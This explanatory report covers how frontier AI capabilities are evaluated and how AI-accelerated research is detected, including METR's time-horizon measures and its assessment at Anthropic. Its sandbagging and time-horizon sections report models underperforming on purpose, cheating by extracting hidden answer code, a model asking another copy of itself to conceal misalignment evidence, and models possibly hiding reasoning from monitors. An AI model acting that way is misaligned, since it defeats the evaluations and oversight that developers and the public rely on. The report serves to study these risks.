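If the harm from a dangerous model would be 100 times the burden of taking precautions, the developer should take them once it thinks there is more than a 1 percent chance that the model is dangerous. It doesn't need to know whether or when the model crossed the threshold. The same reasoning works when the threshold itself is vague, if the probability is replaced by a weight for how strongly the case for calling the model dangerous should count. People will disagree more about that weight than about an ordinary probability.

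Under the formula, even a small probability of a pandemic justifies classifiers that block a narrow range of biology questions, because the burden they impose is small by comparison. Precaution is harder to sustain when it means pausing development, which is far more burdensome. The developer bears most of that burden, while the public gets most of the benefit. Companies may therefore accept "we cannot rule it out" more readily as a reason to add a filter than as a reason to stop development. OpenAI's partial pause on Astra is some evidence against this, but it affected only work that failed to meet the new security requirements.

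Vagueness also lets a company decide in its own favour. Anthropic concedes that developers may differ greatly on what makes a good risk assessment, and thinks that third parties should ultimately judge whether a developer's argument for safety is adequate. It adds that no well-established organisations or procedures exist for such outside review. Under its current policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of carrying out the policy, decide whether a risk assessment is good enough. Its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also approve when the case for going ahead depends heavily on the risks that other companies' models already pose.

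## Why tests can miss capabilities that a model has

Anthropic and OpenAI added safeguards to some models because tests could not rule out a dangerous capability. A test can also appear to rule out a capability that the model does have. The testers may have used a poor prompt or stopped the model too early, or the model may have recognised the test and held back. Other errors overstate a model's capability, for example when its developer has trained it on very similar problems. When a developer is trying to show that a model is below a capability threshold, the errors that lower its score matter most.

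### Better prompts, tools and fine-tuning

The elicitation gap is the difference between what a model does on a test and what it can do when testers use better methods of drawing out its abilities. Researchers found a large gap when they learned to prompt models to reason step by step, long after OpenAI had trained GPT-3.

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain et al., 2023) measures such gains in terms of training compute. Suppose a developer trains a model with compute C, and a new technique raises its score on a test to 60 percent. Without the technique, a model would need more training compute, C′, to reach the same score. The technique's compute-equivalent gain is C′/C.

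One example is Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters that its developers fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on tests of facts and arithmetic. GPT-3 had used about 20 times as much training compute, so learning to use tools improved Toolformer's results on these tests more than a roughly 20-fold increase in training compute would have. The table shows this and three other techniques.

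| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | Computing cost per answer, compared with the plain model |
|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought prompting | More than 9 on many benchmarks | 10 times |
| Fine-tuning to use tools | More than 20 on facts, arithmetic and dates | The same |
| A second model that picks the best of 100 solutions | More than 26 on a maths benchmark | 200 times |
| Software that runs the model as an agent | More than 10 on HumanEval | About 80 times |

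Most of the surveyed techniques had a gain above 5. When a technique needed fine-tuning, the fine-tuning typically cost less than 1 percent as much as the original training. Someone who cannot afford to train a frontier model might therefore be able to improve one considerably.

The individual figures are rough. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own, and inventors of a technique tend to report the benchmarks on which it does best. The measure also becomes unreliable when extra training compute barely helps. For one combination of fine-tuning and majority voting on a maths benchmark, a simple formula gave a 1.2 million-fold gain, and Davidson and colleagues considered some of these estimates implausibly high. They also suspect that combining several techniques gives a smaller gain than the product of the separate gains.

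These gains come from models of 2023 and earlier, and developers have since built some of the techniques into training. A reasoning model already works step by step, so a tester can't expect another ninefold gain from asking it to. But the test set-up can still affect the score. OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 99.9 percent on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of interactive reasoning. The software company MindStudio points out that Astra had an adapter that preserved its reasoning from one step to the next, while the older models in OpenAI's comparison did not. Some of the difference in scores may have come from the adapter.

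Changing a test's set-up doesn't always affect scores much. When METR (2026) moved its software tests to new infrastructure, the move accounted for only a small part of the changes in models' scores. Most of the changes came from new tasks and random variation between runs.

### Deliberate underperformance

A model might also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. It might recognise a test and reason that a high score would lead its developer to restrict or retrain it. Giving the model more time or better tools would not necessarily raise its score, because it would not be trying to succeed. An evaluator can't tell from the score alone how far it understates the model's ability, because the low result looks the same whether the model is unable or unwilling to do better.

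Evaluators have found some of the abilities that sandbagging would require. METR (2026) observed that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had substantial awareness of its situation and reasoned about the test environment. OpenAI also told METR about internal incidents, including attempts by the model to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment. These findings don't show that the model sandbagged, and in METR's tests it more often cheated to get a higher score.

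METR had already looked for sandbagging, or strategic underperformance, when it evaluated GPT-5 in August 2025. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), an AI system reviewed the reasoning that GPT-5 wrote while working on the tasks. The review helped METR conclude that the model was unlikely to be sandbagging. It also caught many cases of cheating, which is some evidence that it could detect misconduct that the model wrote about.

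This method works only if the written reasoning reflects what the model is doing. If a developer penalised a model during training whenever it wrote down a bad intention, the model might learn to leave the intention out and still act on it. An outside tester who saw only the finished model could not tell whether this had happened. METR therefore asked OpenAI to complete an "assurance checklist" about how it had trained GPT-5, and the answers made METR more confident that its results were not misleading.

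METR removed details of the checklist and some long extracts of reasoning from the public report. Sato, a METR staff member, wrote that the redactions did not affect its conclusions. METR's later report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max gives examples of such assurances from OpenAI, which stated that it had not artificially suppressed relevant capabilities and that training had not directly pressured the model to hide misaligned reasoning. The checklist makes the test's assumptions explicit, but outsiders still depend on the developer's answers.

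Another METR experiment suggests that reasoning records are most useful when a model has to reason in writing to do something. The researchers gave models clues to questions the models could not otherwise answer. When a model needed written reasoning to use a clue, the record almost always contained enough information for an automated monitor to detect the clue's use. A complicated plan to fail a long task would probably leave similar traces, but a model might not need any written reasoning to choose a wrong option on a multiple-choice test.

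In its report on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR took some reassurance from how openly the model misbehaved, because this suggested that OpenAI could also have caught something worse. METR would be more worried if future models showed much less misbehaviour, since they might have learned to evade detection. A tester with ordinary pre-release access can't distinguish a model that behaves better from one that is better at hiding its misbehaviour. METR says that telling the two apart would require deep access to the developer's internal systems.

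### Time horizons and cheating

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes half the time. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. They timed people with relevant expertise on two existing sets of tasks, HCAST and RE-Bench, and on 66 new, shorter ones. They then gave the same tasks to AI models and fitted a curve to the results. It can be written as

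P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the model's time horizon, and β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the probability is one half. If β is 1, a value chosen for simplicity, a model with a four-hour horizon completes 80 percent of one-hour tasks and 20 percent of 16-hour tasks.

To estimate a model's time horizon well, testers need tasks that the model sometimes fails. In January 2026, METR enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228, including 31 that take people eight hours or longer. By March, the suite was nearly too easy to measure the best models. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The suite had 19 software engineering tasks that would take a person more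 than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, so the few remaining tasks had a large influence on the estimate.

Cheating made the next measurements even less certain. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same agent software. On one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimate of its time horizon depended mostly on how METR treated these attempts.

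| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the suite's reliable range |

METR usually counts attempts in which the model cheated as failures, which understates the model's ability if it could have solved some of those tasks without cheating. Counting them as successes credits the model with work it did not do. METR considered none of the three figures a robust measurement.

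METR still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It relied on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, which suggested that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. That is a reasonable way to fill a gap in the evidence, but a trend is least useful when a capability has jumped, which is one of the things a pre-release test should detect.

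### METR's update of November 2026

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reports results on a new suite of much longer tasks. On tasks with checkable answers, the best public models reached time horizons of up to 27 hours, compared with about an hour for the best models of March 2025. Time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, or increasing about tenfold a year.

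If this rate continues, the best models will have horizons of about 270 hours by late 2027, and METR will need tasks at least that long. Timing two people on each of 50 tasks of that length would take 27,000 hours of skilled work, or more than 13 years of full-time work for one person, compared with 3,200 hours for 32-hour tasks. METR has already had to rely less on timing people. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that most of the human times in the new suite are estimates.

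People are also becoming less useful as a benchmark. Kinniment and colleagues found that models usually match or beat the skilled people in their study on coding and optimisation tasks. Once a model outperforms everyone in the comparison group, how long those people take is no longer a good guide to the hardest task the model could do.

In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), the LessWrong author ErnestScribbler reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis, but the horizons themselves were less reliable. If the people METR timed were systematically faster or slower than typical experts, by about as much as individuals differ from one another, the horizons would be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. For a model with a measured horizon of 27 hours,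 the range would be 12 to 62 hours. At the current pace, a factor of 2.3 represents a little over four months of progress.

The analysis could not rule out that METR gave its harder tasks to stronger experts. If METR did, those tasks would seem shorter than they are for a typical expert, and the measured doubling time would be wrong.

Equal multiples of task length may also represent unequal amounts of progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) recalculated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks, using a more flexible curve. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI systems than tasks that take people two minutes. Going from a three-minute to a 30-minute horizon was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that no measure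 of AI capability has reliably equal steps. If so, a developer can see that one model scores higher than another but can't tell from the scores how close either is to a dangerous level.

Cotra wonders whether the time horizon will remain useful for very long tasks. An hour of debugging is almost impossible to divide among several people, but many months-long projects consist of separate pieces that each take a few weeks. If AI agents could divide such projects well enough, a model with an 80-hour horizon might make steady progress on a project of any length. Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work, because people on a project benefit from understanding the whole. To the extent that it does work, tests of a single agent will underestimate what a team of agents can do.

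METR also included work that a program can't check, which is even harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes a task in which models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers scored the designs. The researchers considered none of the designs useful, although they rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", while models a year earlier had been clearly below it. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. There are few such tasks, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends on them to remain difficult to establish.

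Outside testers also often have little time. METR (2026) evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 before its release using five tasks and ten business days of access. It said this work was not meant to verify whether the model complied with any of Anthropic's thresholds. METR (2026) later judged Claude Mythos 5.2 substantially better than Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, based mainly on one AI research task and on information from Anthropic. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR measures some models late and may skip others because its capacity is limited.

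Many other benchmarks have reached their limit. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 98 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath and 100 percent on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity benchmark. A model that could only just complete ExploitBench would score the same as a far stronger one, so the benchmark can no longer help evaluators judge how close a model is to OpenAI's Critical threshold for cyberattack.

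### Scores that overstate what a model can do

Even if no benchmark questions have leaked into the training data, a developer can raise a model's score by training it on similar tasks. Epoch AI found that AI progress had accelerated on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Developers have worked specifically on these areas, which are well suited to reinforcement learning because a program can check the answers. Epoch AI cautions that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks that are harder to check.

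Even in programming, automatic tests can miss much of what makes work useful. In 2025, METR gave an AI agent a small set of real software tasks. The agent's code often passed all the automatic tests but very rarely passed manual review.

In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks that Epoch AI's staff do and graded the results by hand against the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. No model met that standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 percent, although the two score about the same on the Epoch Capabilities Index. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and keep their first attempt. They also had trouble picking out the most important findings, and preferred their own work to better work by people.

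This is a demanding standard, and two Claude models did reach a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. The tasks came from a single organisation, so another employer might rank the models differently. But a 17-point difference between two models with nearly equal index scores is large, and someone choosing between them by the index would have missed it.

OpenAI has also found that its models do worse on tasks its employees give them than on the tasks in METR's original suite. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) used figures from OpenAI and Google to estimate the length of internal task that models complete 80 percent of the time, which was about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and nine minutes at Google. Estimates based on METR's chart were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Naam derived these longer estimates indirectly, from the models' scores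 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so the ratios include any error in that conversion, but the difference is in the same direction as the one OpenAI reported.

In its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR treated benchmark results as a rough upper limit on real-world ability because, it said, agents rarely do as well in real-world settings as on benchmarks. That rule suits ordinary office work, where instructions are unclear and standards unstated, but it is less safe for tasks with a precisely defined goal. According to Cotra, by March 2026 AI agents had written a web browser and a C compiler, which would take a person weeks or months, and had done better than their measured time horizons suggested. Breaking into a particular computer also has a clear goal, and an attacker can check whether an attempt has worked.

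### What a developer can conclude from a result

A high score on a well-run test shows that the model can do similar tasks under similar conditions, about as reliably. If the developer has ruled out cheating and leaked answers, the score can be enough to establish that the model has a dangerous capability. For example, a working exploit for current software is direct evidence of such a capability.

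A low score only limits how often a model is likely to succeed under the conditions tested. If a model fails all 50 attempts at an exploit, we can be 95 percent confident that its success rate with that prompt and those tools is below about 6 percent. At a success rate of 6 percent, an attacker who made 100 independent attempts would still almost certainly succeed at least once. The result is also weak evidence of how the model would do with better tools or further training.

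A developer can be more confident that a model lacks a capability if skilled testers have tried the best available methods, including fine-tuning, and have checked the model's reasoning for signs that it held back. Davidson and colleagues suggest also allowing for techniques not yet invented by adding a safety buffer, which means starting protective measures below the level of capability considered dangerous. If a developer expected new techniques over the next year to improve a model as much as a tenfold increase in training compute would, it would apply the safeguards to any model that such an improvement could make dangerous. A model with public weights needs a larger buffer, because its developer can't take it back when someone finds a better technique.

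## Detecting that AI has begun to accelerate AI research

The tests described so far each measure what one model can do, but the threshold for AI research also depends on how fast a company's models are improving. To measure that, the company has to compare models it made over many months and work out how much of any change is due to AI. On 10 November 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had met its own threshold of this kind. It based this conclusion on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

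The rate of research progress also takes time to measure. A single working exploit is enough to show that a model can write one. But when research speeds up, the company needs results from several new models to distinguish a change in trend from one unusually good model, and by then progress has been faster for months.

### The feedback loop

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides the feedback loop behind an intelligence explosion into three stages:

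1. More capable AI does more research work, as if the company had hired more or better researchers.
2. The extra labour increases the total research effort, which also depends on the computing power available for experiments.
3. The extra effort produces more capable AI.

An intelligence explosion requires each cycle of the loop to take less time than the last. Two things make this less likely. Researchers with more ideas still need chips to test them, which weakens the second stage. Improvements also get harder to find once researchers have made the easy ones, which weakens the third.

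Suppose each improvement in AI multiplies research effort by e and makes the next improvement d times as hard. The next improvement then takes d/e times as long, so progress accelerates only if e is greater than d.

Suppose, for example, that each improvement triples research labour while the supply of chips stays the same. If labour and chips matter equally, research effort rises by the square root of 3, or about 1.73. If each improvement is 1.5 times as hard as the last, it takes 13 percent less time, and after ten rounds an improvement takes less than a quarter of the original time. If each is twice as hard, it takes 15 percent longer, and the loop slows down. AI would be doing a growing share of the research in both cases, so heavy use of AI does not show that an explosion has begun. A 13 percent drop in the time from one model to the next would also be easy to miss.

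A longer analysis by Forethought, the research organisation that published Davidson's essay, examines two obstacles. A fixed amount of computing power limits how many experiments can run in parallel, and training each new generation of models could take months. Forethought thinks both would slow progress but might not stop the acceleration, because better algorithms have made experiments and training runs more efficient in the past.

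### How companies define the threshold

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each define this threshold partly by what AI can do and partly by how fast it is improving. The table paraphrases Anthropic's policy of July 2026, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 and Google DeepMind's framework of September 2025.

| Company | What AI can do | Pace of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost | The company observes or expects progress at twice the earlier rate, plausibly because of AI |
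| OpenAI | **High:** help as much as giving every researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. **Critical:** act as a superhuman research scientist | **Critical:** produce a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |
| Google DeepMind | Fully automate the work of any Google team that is improving AI, at a comparable cost | Its use has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past |

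*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains how Anthropic measures the pace of AI progress. The pace has doubled if models improve as much in one year as they would have in two at the baseline rate. Anthropic compares its pace with the pace it would have expected without significant help from AI, and with the fastest sustained pace it has seen without such help.

The second condition is that automation, rather than extra staff or chips, plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling. The trend must also seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration if it continues. This requirement connects the threshold to the feedback loop, since a company could double its pace once and then stay there.

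OpenAI's criterion for pace is much harder to meet. A company that went five times as fast as the 2024 rate for four months would make 20 months' worth of progress at that rate before it had clearly met the criterion. OpenAI treats this criterion as a lagging indicator and a superhuman research scientist as the leading one, so it could act earlier if it recognised such a system. Google DeepMind gives no figure for "substantially", and its wording covers only acceleration that has already happened. Of the three companies' definitions of a faster pace, only Anthropic's explicitly includes expected acceleration.

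### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most thorough outside attempt to measure an acceleration inside a company is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing data.

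METR called its access "unprecedented," as quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The access also included measurements from pretraining and reinforcement learning, and forecasts for a future model. But Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic could refuse individual requests, and that METR neither asked for nor received a chance to try the unreleased models.

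METR's main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. For a model that Anthropic never released, METR could use the date most employees got access, so internal and public models fit on one timeline. METR then compared the rate of improvement since October 2025 with the rate from March 2024 to October 2025.

| Basis of the estimate | Recent pace compared with the earlier pace |
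|---|---|
| Main AECI analysis | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Alternative choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

METR suggests two explanations for why the figure is lower when all developers are included. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make part of the apparent acceleration an artefact, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

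The overall judgement covers only well-specified tasks. AI research may depend heavily on decisions whose success takes a long time to confirm, such as choosing a new research direction, an example Newsroom America mentions. If so, the index could rise quickly while some of the most important research skills improve more slowly.

METR guesses that AI is responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration, but calls this judgement substantially uncertain. If the overall pace of progress has doubled, and AI accounts for 80 percent of the increase on a logarithmic scale, AI alone would have multiplied the pace by 2^0.8, or about 1.74. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, similarly put AI's contribution at 1.7 times.

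METR is confident that faster growth in training compute, an obvious alternative explanation, did not cause the acceleration. It thinks factors other than AI probably contributed in late 2025. It saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks over the next 12 months, but it isn't confident about this.

Readers can't check most of the reasoning behind these judgements. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and it redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid revealing information that could speed up other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe the kinds of evidence removed. It adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations remain very uncertain. The public evidence is therefore much stronger for the claim that the index has risen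 faster than for the claim that AI is the main cause.

Davidson uses METR's findings to reassess each stage of the loop:

- **Capability to labour:** AI's contribution to research labour grew very quickly while index scores rose by about two years' worth of progress. Davidson now thinks this stage is much stronger than he did before.
- **Labour to research effort:** Progress doubled without faster growth in training compute, which counts against the idea that extra labour barely helps. Compute could still cap the speed-up at several times today's pace, so he considers this stage only slightly stronger.
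- **Research effort to capability:** Some of the improvement may have come from progress simply being easier than expected, which makes this stage a bit stronger.

He concludes that an intelligence explosion has become more likely but that the evidence "could still go either way". Lifland and colleagues are more confident. They all expect AI to become a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, meaning that a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI.

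### Other explanations for the faster trend

Anthropic's rate of progress may have doubled because of large-scale reinforcement learning, with little contribution from AI doing research. Nostalgebraist thinks reinforcement learning gave Anthropic the same boost in late 2025 that it had given OpenAI in 2024, when coding agents weren't yet good enough to help much. If coding agents had caused a second doubling, the frontier should now be moving about four times as fast as it did before 2024, but each company's rate of progress seems to have doubled only once.

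Reasoning models can plausibly explain a change of that size. Epoch AI found that on three measures of capability, separate trends for reasoning models and other models fitted the data well. The reasoning models made a one-off jump, then improved two to three times as fast as the others. Other curves fitted some of the measures equally well, and a fourth measure showed no acceleration. Epoch AI cautions that several changes arrived within a few months, including heavier reinforcement learning and more computing time per answer, so the split doesn't isolate a single cause.

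Another possibility is that Anthropic's models made a one-off jump with Claude Mythos Preview and then carried on improving at the old rate. Mowshowitz thinks the results from public models alone fit this explanation, but those from unreleased models do not, because they continue the steeper trend. Including the most recent unreleased models raises the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9 times.

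The redrawn graphs in *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) suggest that a jump at Mythos Preview, combined with a later trend about 1.6 times as steep as the earlier one, fits the data well. However, the error bars are very large, and dprkay acknowledges that the whole pattern may be noise. If the jump is real, less of the year's progress comes from a lasting acceleration than METR's single steeper line implies.

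The unreleased models are good evidence against a jump alone, but they don't refute nostalgebraist, because large-scale reinforcement learning would also make the trend steeper for a long time, as it did at OpenAI. METR answers that AI has become the main reason the faster pace continues, whatever started it, but the evidence for this is mostly redacted. Some Anthropic staff also had other explanations. According to dprkay, two of the 11 researchers METR quotes mentioned hiring, and another favoured a non-AI factor that Anthropic redacted.

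More time would help separate these explanations. If reinforcement learning was the main cause, Anthropic's trend should stay roughly straight at its new slope. If AI is increasingly speeding up research, the trend should get steeper again, and OpenAI should see a second acceleration as its staff rely more on agents. The faster fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss in 2026 may be a sign of this, but OpenAI may also have been catching up on delayed work.

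Someone who doubts AI's role would still have some reason to expect faster progress. Davidson points out that if AI contributed little labour, the same research effort must have produced more progress than expected. In that case the third stage of the loop is stronger, unless the company greatly increased its staff or experimental compute.

### How long detection takes

A company may notice an acceleration late. For example, suppose its models have been improving by 15 points a year on an index like the ECI, the pace suddenly rises to 29, and each model's score has a margin of error of 4 points either way.

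| Time since the change | Points above the old trend |
|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.2 |
| 3 months | 3.5 |
| 6 months | 7 |
| 12 months | 14 |

After three months, the models have gained about 7 points instead of fewer than 4, but the difference of 3.5 points is still within the margin of error for a single score. An observer could reasonably attribute one high result to chance or to a particularly good model. After six months, the difference is nearly twice the margin of error.

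Testing more models helps, but testing over a longer period helps more. If the company tests four models spread evenly over three months, and their errors are independent, the 95 percent confidence interval for the annual pace extends about 21 points either way. That is too wide to distinguish 29 points a year from 15. If the four models are spread over a full year, the interval extends about 5 points either way.

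If AI helps someone discover a better pretraining method, benchmark scores will not improve until the company has tested the method and trained a model with it. dprkay guesses that this takes three to six months for pretraining, and less for later training. A company that then needed six months of scores to see the new trend would discover the acceleration nine months to a year after it began.

In its first filing for its share sale, on 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration of AI research until afterwards. In an amended version on 2 November, it acknowledged that it had already experienced this delay. Zinner found the change by comparing the two versions.

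Outsiders wait even longer, because they usually see a model's scores only at release. Anthropic's reports also lag behind events. Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the August 2026 report covered developments only up to 15 July. He would have found that delay acceptable a year earlier, but he thinks it is long at the current pace.

### Whether "twice as fast" depends on the scale

Even perfectly accurate scores would not show how much progress had accelerated, because a one-point gain may not represent the same improvement everywhere on the index. As Lewis argues, this is true of every measure of AI capability.

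Suppose a company's best score rises from 130 to 145 in one year and to 174 in the next. In points, the annual gain has nearly doubled. But if each point above 145 represented half as much real improvement as each point below it, the two gains would be almost equal. Rescaling the points this way would not change how the models rank.

A steady rise in the index can also hide acceleration. dprkay notes that such a rise corresponds to exponential growth in time horizons. Progress measured in hours of human work would therefore speed up every year even if the index rose at a constant rate. The index might also be biased towards a straight line, because people design new benchmarks in response to what the latest models can do.

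A sudden change in the rate of progress depends less on the choice of scale than a gradual one does. Any smooth rescaling stretches scores just before and just after the change by nearly the same factor, so a rate that doubles at that point on one scale also doubles on the other. However, METR's estimate compares the average rate over 19 months with the average rate over about a year, and the scores are so few and noisy that it is hard to tell a sharp break from a gradual curve.

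Anthropic's definition partly avoids the problem by measuring an improvement by the number of years the old pace would have taken to produce it. People understand years, but calculating the number requires extending the old trend to levels that no model had reached. A straight line on one scale is a curve on another, so the choice of scale could determine whether an estimate of 1.9 should really be above or below 2.

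### Staff surveys, code and research judgement

A company might get an earlier and larger signal by trying to measure how much AI helps its researchers than by waiting for better models. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) argues that AI must far more than double research labour to double the pace of progress. Cotra works for METR but did not take part in its assessment.

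Capabilities improve through larger training runs and better algorithms. If each originally supplied half of the progress, algorithms would have to improve three times as fast to double the overall rate, assuming training compute kept growing at the same rate. If algorithms supplied two-thirds, they would have to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three times to allow for uncertainty about the speed-up and AI's share of it.

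Researchers also need computing power to test new algorithms. Cotra assumes that labour and experimental compute matter equally:

research output ∝ √(labour × compute)

If compute is unchanged, labour has to rise by the square of the increase in output, so two to three times the output requires four to nine times the labour. Faster research also uses up the easy improvements sooner, so the labour needed keeps growing. Cotra roughly estimates the current figure at ten times, close to the 12 times that Anthropic staff have reported informally.

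The result depends heavily on the formula. If output instead rose with the two-thirds power of labour, the range of four to nine would fall to about three to five. The agreement with the staff's own figure also provides only limited support, because self-reported productivity gains have been unreliable. In a randomised trial that METR published in 2025, experienced programmers believed that AI tools had made them about 20 percent faster, but the tools had made them 19 percent slower.

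METR (2026) thought the staff survey Anthropic used in its February 2026 risk report provided little evidence about the level of risk because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. METR also objected that Anthropic's argument did not account for the possibility that AI could substantially accelerate research before it could fully automate it.

Anthropic later reported a survey in which staff estimated that Mythos had made them about four times as productive. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asked exactly what the survey question was and how long staff had spent answering it. Under Cotra's assumptions, a true fourfold increase in labour would double the rate of algorithmic improvement. If algorithms accounted for half of the original progress, overall progress would then be 50% faster. Staff can therefore report a large productivity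 gain while the company is still well below its threshold.

People may also do different work when they have AI. A researcher might make ten charts in the time that one used to take, but nine of them may have little value. METR (2026) therefore asked separately about speed and the value of the finished work in a survey of AI use. Controlled trials could avoid relying on people's impressions, but they are getting harder to run. In METR's (2026) updated trial of programmers, 30 to 50 percent of participants said they were withholding some tasks from the trial because they did not want to do them without AI. The trial probably missed many of the tasks on which AI helped most, so its result is likely to be a lower bound on the speedup.

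Lines of code are easier to count but also hard to interpret. Suppose researchers spent half their time coding and half on other work, and every project needed a fixed amount of each. Even if AI made coding instantaneous, they could finish only twice as many projects, which would need twice as much code. If their code output rose by much more than that, either extra code can replace some of the other work or much of the extra code is not very useful.

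METR's Thomas Kwa used a model of this kind to argue that, given the growth of Anthropic's code output, AI has plausibly more than doubled its researchers' productivity. Others at METR disagree. In one version of the calculation, in which AI helps less with high-stakes code, productivity rises by a factor of 2.3 to 2.7. Kwa's note, which METR (2026) also published, lists ways the calculation could be wrong. AI may write more than twice as many lines for the same function, or speed people up mainly on code that is worth 5 to 20 percent as much as ordinary code. Researchers may also write unnecessary code because they enjoy working with AI.

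A company could also test research judgement directly by giving its models open-ended research problems and having them design the experiments and interpret the results. The same coding agent would run every experiment, so differences in the models' coding ability would have little effect on the scores.

The results would bear on the second stage of Davidson's loop. If a company can learn as much from fewer experiments, a fixed supply of chips holds it back less. Under Cotra's formula, making experiments twice as efficient would multiply research output by about 1.4 without extra labour. But a few test problems may not represent the work of a frontier company, where researchers also have to choose which problems to work on. METR's test comes closer to that work, because models had to design new evaluations. They produced none that METR's staff found useful.

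Anthropic already tests how well its models could substitute for its researchers. Mowshowitz reports that Mythos Preview scored 54.8 percent on this test, Mythos 5 scored 50.3 percent and an unreleased model scored 62.8 percent. Such a test could give a warning before the index shows a new trend, because it can be run on a single model. Anthropic would still have to estimate how much a better score would speed up its research.

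### How Anthropic decided

Anthropic's assessment changed considerably between August and November 2026.

| Date | Assessment |
|---|---|
| August | Anthropic reported publicly that AI was accelerating its research by less than a factor of two |
| Late September | Anthropic estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times when it released Claude Opus 5.5 |
| 2 November | Anthropic warned investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold |
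| 5 November | METR estimated that progress was about twice as fast as before |
| 9 November | Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that Claude Mythos 5.2 itself had not met the threshold |
| 10 November | Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, citing its expectations and overall pace |

The August figure was closer to the threshold than the public wording suggested. METR calculated from a private version of the report that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97 times. According to Brinsa, Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two.

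METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe. The review also considered it plausible that the company had crossed the threshold by then, although most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking it had not. The estimate was 1.97, and its margin of error was far larger than the 0.03 separating it from the threshold, so the data could not show whether Anthropic had crossed it.

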